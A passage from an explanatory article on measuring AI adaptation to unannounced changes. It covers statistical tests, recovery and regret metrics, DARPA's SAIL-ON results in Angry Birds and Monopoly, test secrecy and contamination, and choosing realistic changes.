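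This gives 10 points, with an interval from about 3 to 17. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, calculates how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. If tiles and cards were equally hard, each of the 52 problems solved in only one version would be as likely to be solved with tiles as with cards. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 16 would then happen less than 1% of the time, so the interference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

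The 2-point surface loss is much less certain. If the system solved ten problems only in the original version and six only in the relabelled one, the interval runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the true loss could be zero. The alternative estimate of 12 points for interference combines both comparisons, so its interval is wider, roughly 4 to 20 points if the errors in the two comparisons are independent.

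These intervals apply only to this rule change. All 200 problems use the same new rule, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would cope with a different one. Ten rule changes with 20 problems each would be a better test of general adaptability. The tester would then have to treat the ten rules as the independent cases, because results on problems that share a rule tend to be correlated. The interval would usually be wider than if all 200 problems were treated as independent, but it would reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

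### Measure the recovery

First attempts don't show how quickly a system learns from its mistakes. Suppose two systems get feedback after every problem, and their scores since the change are as follows:

| Problems since the change | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20% | 60% |
| 21–40 | 40% | 60% |
| 41–60 | 60% | 60% |
| 61–80 | 80% | 60% |
| 81–100 | 80% | 60% |

One measure is how long a system takes to recover to a target score. If the target is 80%, system A reaches it in the fourth block and system B never does. A fairer target than the old score is a fixed share of the score that a system trained only on the new rule reaches. The old score is often a poor target because the new task may be harder. Requiring a system to reach the target in two blocks in a row reduces the risk of mistaking luck for recovery.

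The area under the adaptation curve takes the whole period into account. Divided by the number of problems, it is just the average score:

$$A_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the system's chance of solving problem $t$. System A averages 56% over the 100 problems and system B averages 60%, so B comes out ahead even though it never improved. If both stayed at their final levels for another 100 problems, A would average 68% and B 60%. The tester should therefore fix the length in advance, preferably to match how long a system would have to adapt in real use.

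Regret compares the system with a policy that knows the new rule from the start. If that policy solves problem $t$ with probability $p^*_t$, the regret is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}(p^*_t - p_t).$$

If the informed policy solves 90% of the problems, system A's regret is 34 problems and system B's is 30. When both systems face the same problems, regret and the area always rank them in the same order. Unlike the area, regret also shows a loss when the score hasn't dropped. For example, if the score rewards shorter routes, regret shows the loss when an agent keeps walking around harmless lava.

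### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

From 2019 to 2023, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on unannounced changes. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA objected that researchers often tested their systems on changes they had invented themselves. It also asked for performance to be measured against how much experience a system had gained since the change, such as the number of poker hands it had played since sevens suddenly became wild.

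*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which ten teams designed agents and six designed the tests, with a firewall between them. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, balancing a pole on a cart, and recognising images and activities. By the end, each agent had to handle eight kinds of change in three domains, plus a military simulation.

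In *NovPhy* (2023), Gamage, Pinto and colleagues applied all eight kinds of change to Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds at pigs with a slingshot. The table pairs their changes with Holder and colleagues' examples from chess. It also shows the final success rates of people, and of DQN (one of the algorithms from the Atari tests) with and without a component for adapting to changes.

| Kind | Chess example | Angry Birds change | People | DQN | DQN with adaptation |
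|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | An object has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 73% |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer to move | A rising air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs you your own | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
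| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap places | The slingshot moves to the right | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Environment | All pieces advance every three turns | Gravity is reversed | 92% | 0% | 1% |
| Goals | Capturing one of each piece wins | The air current pushes down | 78% | 7% | 45% |
| Events | Captured pieces return later | A storm follows the first bird's death | 76% | 27% | 21% |

Not all of these are structural changes. An opponent who takes longer to move doesn't change which move is best, and the new colour in Angry Birds is mostly a surface change. In their trials, Gamage and colleagues paired ordinary tasks with changed ones in which the old solution would no longer work.

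The zeros are less informative than they look because the agents aimed with a supplied program that assumed ordinary gravity and a slingshot on the left. When those assumptions were wrong, learning a better strategy helped little. People didn't have this obstacle, so these two rows mainly compare people's performance to that of a faulty aiming program.

In other respects, the comparison favoured the agents. They had 40 tasks after each change, with final scores taken from the last 20, while the 47 people had four tasks, with final scores taken from the last two. The learning agents were also told when the change happened, while the people had to notice it, which they usually did on the first changed task. DQN with adaptation eventually beat people at the magnetic tasks, but it needed more than the four tasks that people had. The agents date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide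 to what systems can do in late 2026.

### What the SAIL-ON scores mean

In the Monopoly tests, an agent played a series of games against three fixed opponents, and the rules changed at a point the agent's designers didn't know. In an example from Kejriwal and Thomas, the rules change in game 10 of a 40-game series and stay changed. The agent had to report when it noticed the change, and evaluators recorded its win rate over all the changed games and towards the end of the series.

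The programme also compared each agent with a baseline agent that had no means of adapting. If $P_{\text{agent}}$ and $P_{\text{base}}$ are their scores, the two main measures are

$$\text{reaction} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{base, before}}}, \qquad \text{advantage} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{base, after}}}.$$

Holder and colleagues describe two measures, novelty reaction performance and performance task improvement. Evaluators calculated the agent's advantage over the baseline for the first 10% of changed tasks, the last 10% and the whole period. A value of one half means the agent did no better than the baseline.

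An agent can have a high reaction score and still perform worse than it did before the change. The Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* had a reaction score of 113% after one group of changes. But the baseline's win rate was only 65%, so the agent won about 74% of its games, down from about 79% before the change. The advantage measure has a different weakness, since it is undefined if both agents score zero, as several did in Angry Birds.

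That Monopoly agent detected every change in eight of the nine groups, with no false alarms, and 80% of the changes in the ninth. It missed some changes because they had no effect until a player did something specific. For example, one mattered only to a player who owned all the green properties, which are expensive to collect. Evaluators should count trials like these separately, as with the episodes in which Alderete and colleagues' agent answered before testing the new rule.

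Whether an agent noticed a change was also a poor predictor of how well it coped. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) reports an agent that noticed 73.8% of the hidden changes to Monopoly. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed one, probably because some changes didn't require a new strategy.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) has a more striking example, from evaluations of another Monopoly agent:

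| Condition | Agent's wins | Best competitor's wins | Changes agent noticed | Changes competitor noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 76% | 64% | – | – |
| Hardest new kinds of object | 29% | 43% | 48% | 24% |

In one of the nine groups of changes, the agent noticed twice as many changes as its best competitor but won far fewer games. This looks like a crossover, because the agent had been ahead under the ordinary rules. The table may use a different "best competitor" in each row, which would weaken this evidence. In the other eight groups, the agent won more games than its best competitor.

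Holder and colleagues draw similar lessons from the whole programme. An agent's performance after a change didn't depend directly on how accurately it detected the change, and being able to describe the change didn't help much either. Some agents coped without adapting because their method didn't rely on whatever had changed. The team also found no clear way to predict how hard a change would be, which is a good reason to measure its difficulty with people or untrained systems. Their account is partly a self-assessment, since one of them, Ted Senator, managed the programme at DARPA, and they report lessons rather than overall scores.

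### Keep the answers from leaking

A test of adaptation loses much of its value once developers know what will change. SAIL-ON's evaluators therefore hid their changes and didn't tell teams which ones their agents had missed. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. A sensible compromise is to publish old changes once new ones have replaced them. The Monopoly evaluators did something similar, periodically releasing small sets of changes they had already used.

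Although the details of the change were secret, the teams knew that some rule would probably change. They could build agents that constantly looked for a change, which a designer of ordinary software might never think to do. Trials without any change help show how much this hurts performance, since an agent that is too sensitive to possible changes will raise false alarms or waste moves checking rules that still hold.

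An agent may also detect the change from an irrelevant clue, such as a new field in the game's data. Kejriwal and Thomas asked teams not to exploit clues like this and relied on their good faith. Adding meaningless format changes to some trials where the rules stay the same would be a stronger safeguard, because the clue would no longer predict a new rule.

A further problem is that language models may train on the variants in published tests. If a model has trained on thousands of sums in base 9, a test in base 9 no longer measures how it handles an unfamiliar base. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk in part of SciGame by using laws from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised these laws, but they may still have trained on the same types of alteration.

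Testers can look for this kind of practice by comparing a model's performance on a published variant and on a new one that people find equally hard. If the model does much better on the published variant, it has probably trained on it or on something very similar. Such training is fine if the aim is to prepare a system for known changes. But to measure how it copes with unfamiliar ones, testers should hold back whole kinds of change, not just individual examples. For example, a system that has practised with new rules about which card wins could be tested on a new scoring rule.

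### Choose changes that matter in use

A completely unexpected change can still not be worth testing. For SAIL-ON's military simulation, Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain*, advised testers to avoid "nuisance" changes. In their main example, a fighter jet has to reach an ammunition store guarded by missiles. The jet's software plans a route using an assumed missile range, but the real range is longer, so the route that looked safe passes within reach of the missiles.

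They also list sensors that stop sending data and sensors that send false data. Both failures are realistic, but they test different abilities. A system can tell that something is wrong when a sensor goes silent, but it can detect false data only by comparing it with other evidence. A test with only silent sensors could therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

A computer can also screen candidate changes. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a process that tests whether a change to Monopoly raises or lowers a baseline agent's win rate. To establish the usual rate, researchers ran 20 sets of 10,000 games. The screening filters out changes with no effect on the baseline agent, but it can also discard useful ones. If a new rule makes a better strategy possible but the baseline agent never tries it, the win rate stays the same.

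If the tester screens possible changes and keeps only those that hurt one system most, that system's average drop in performance will be larger than its drop from a typical change. This is fine for finding weaknesses but unfair for comparing that system with others. A fairer comparison would use a random sample from a list of plausible changes drawn up before any system is tested.

Testers can consult incident records and the people who do the work to list the assumptions that a system depends on, how often each one fails and how much harm a failure does. For a hospital's sepsis alert, a change in what a fever usually means is a better test than a new layout for the patient's records, even if the new layout lowers the alert's score more. The hospital controls the layout and can check it before it goes live, but a new disease can change what a fever means without warning.
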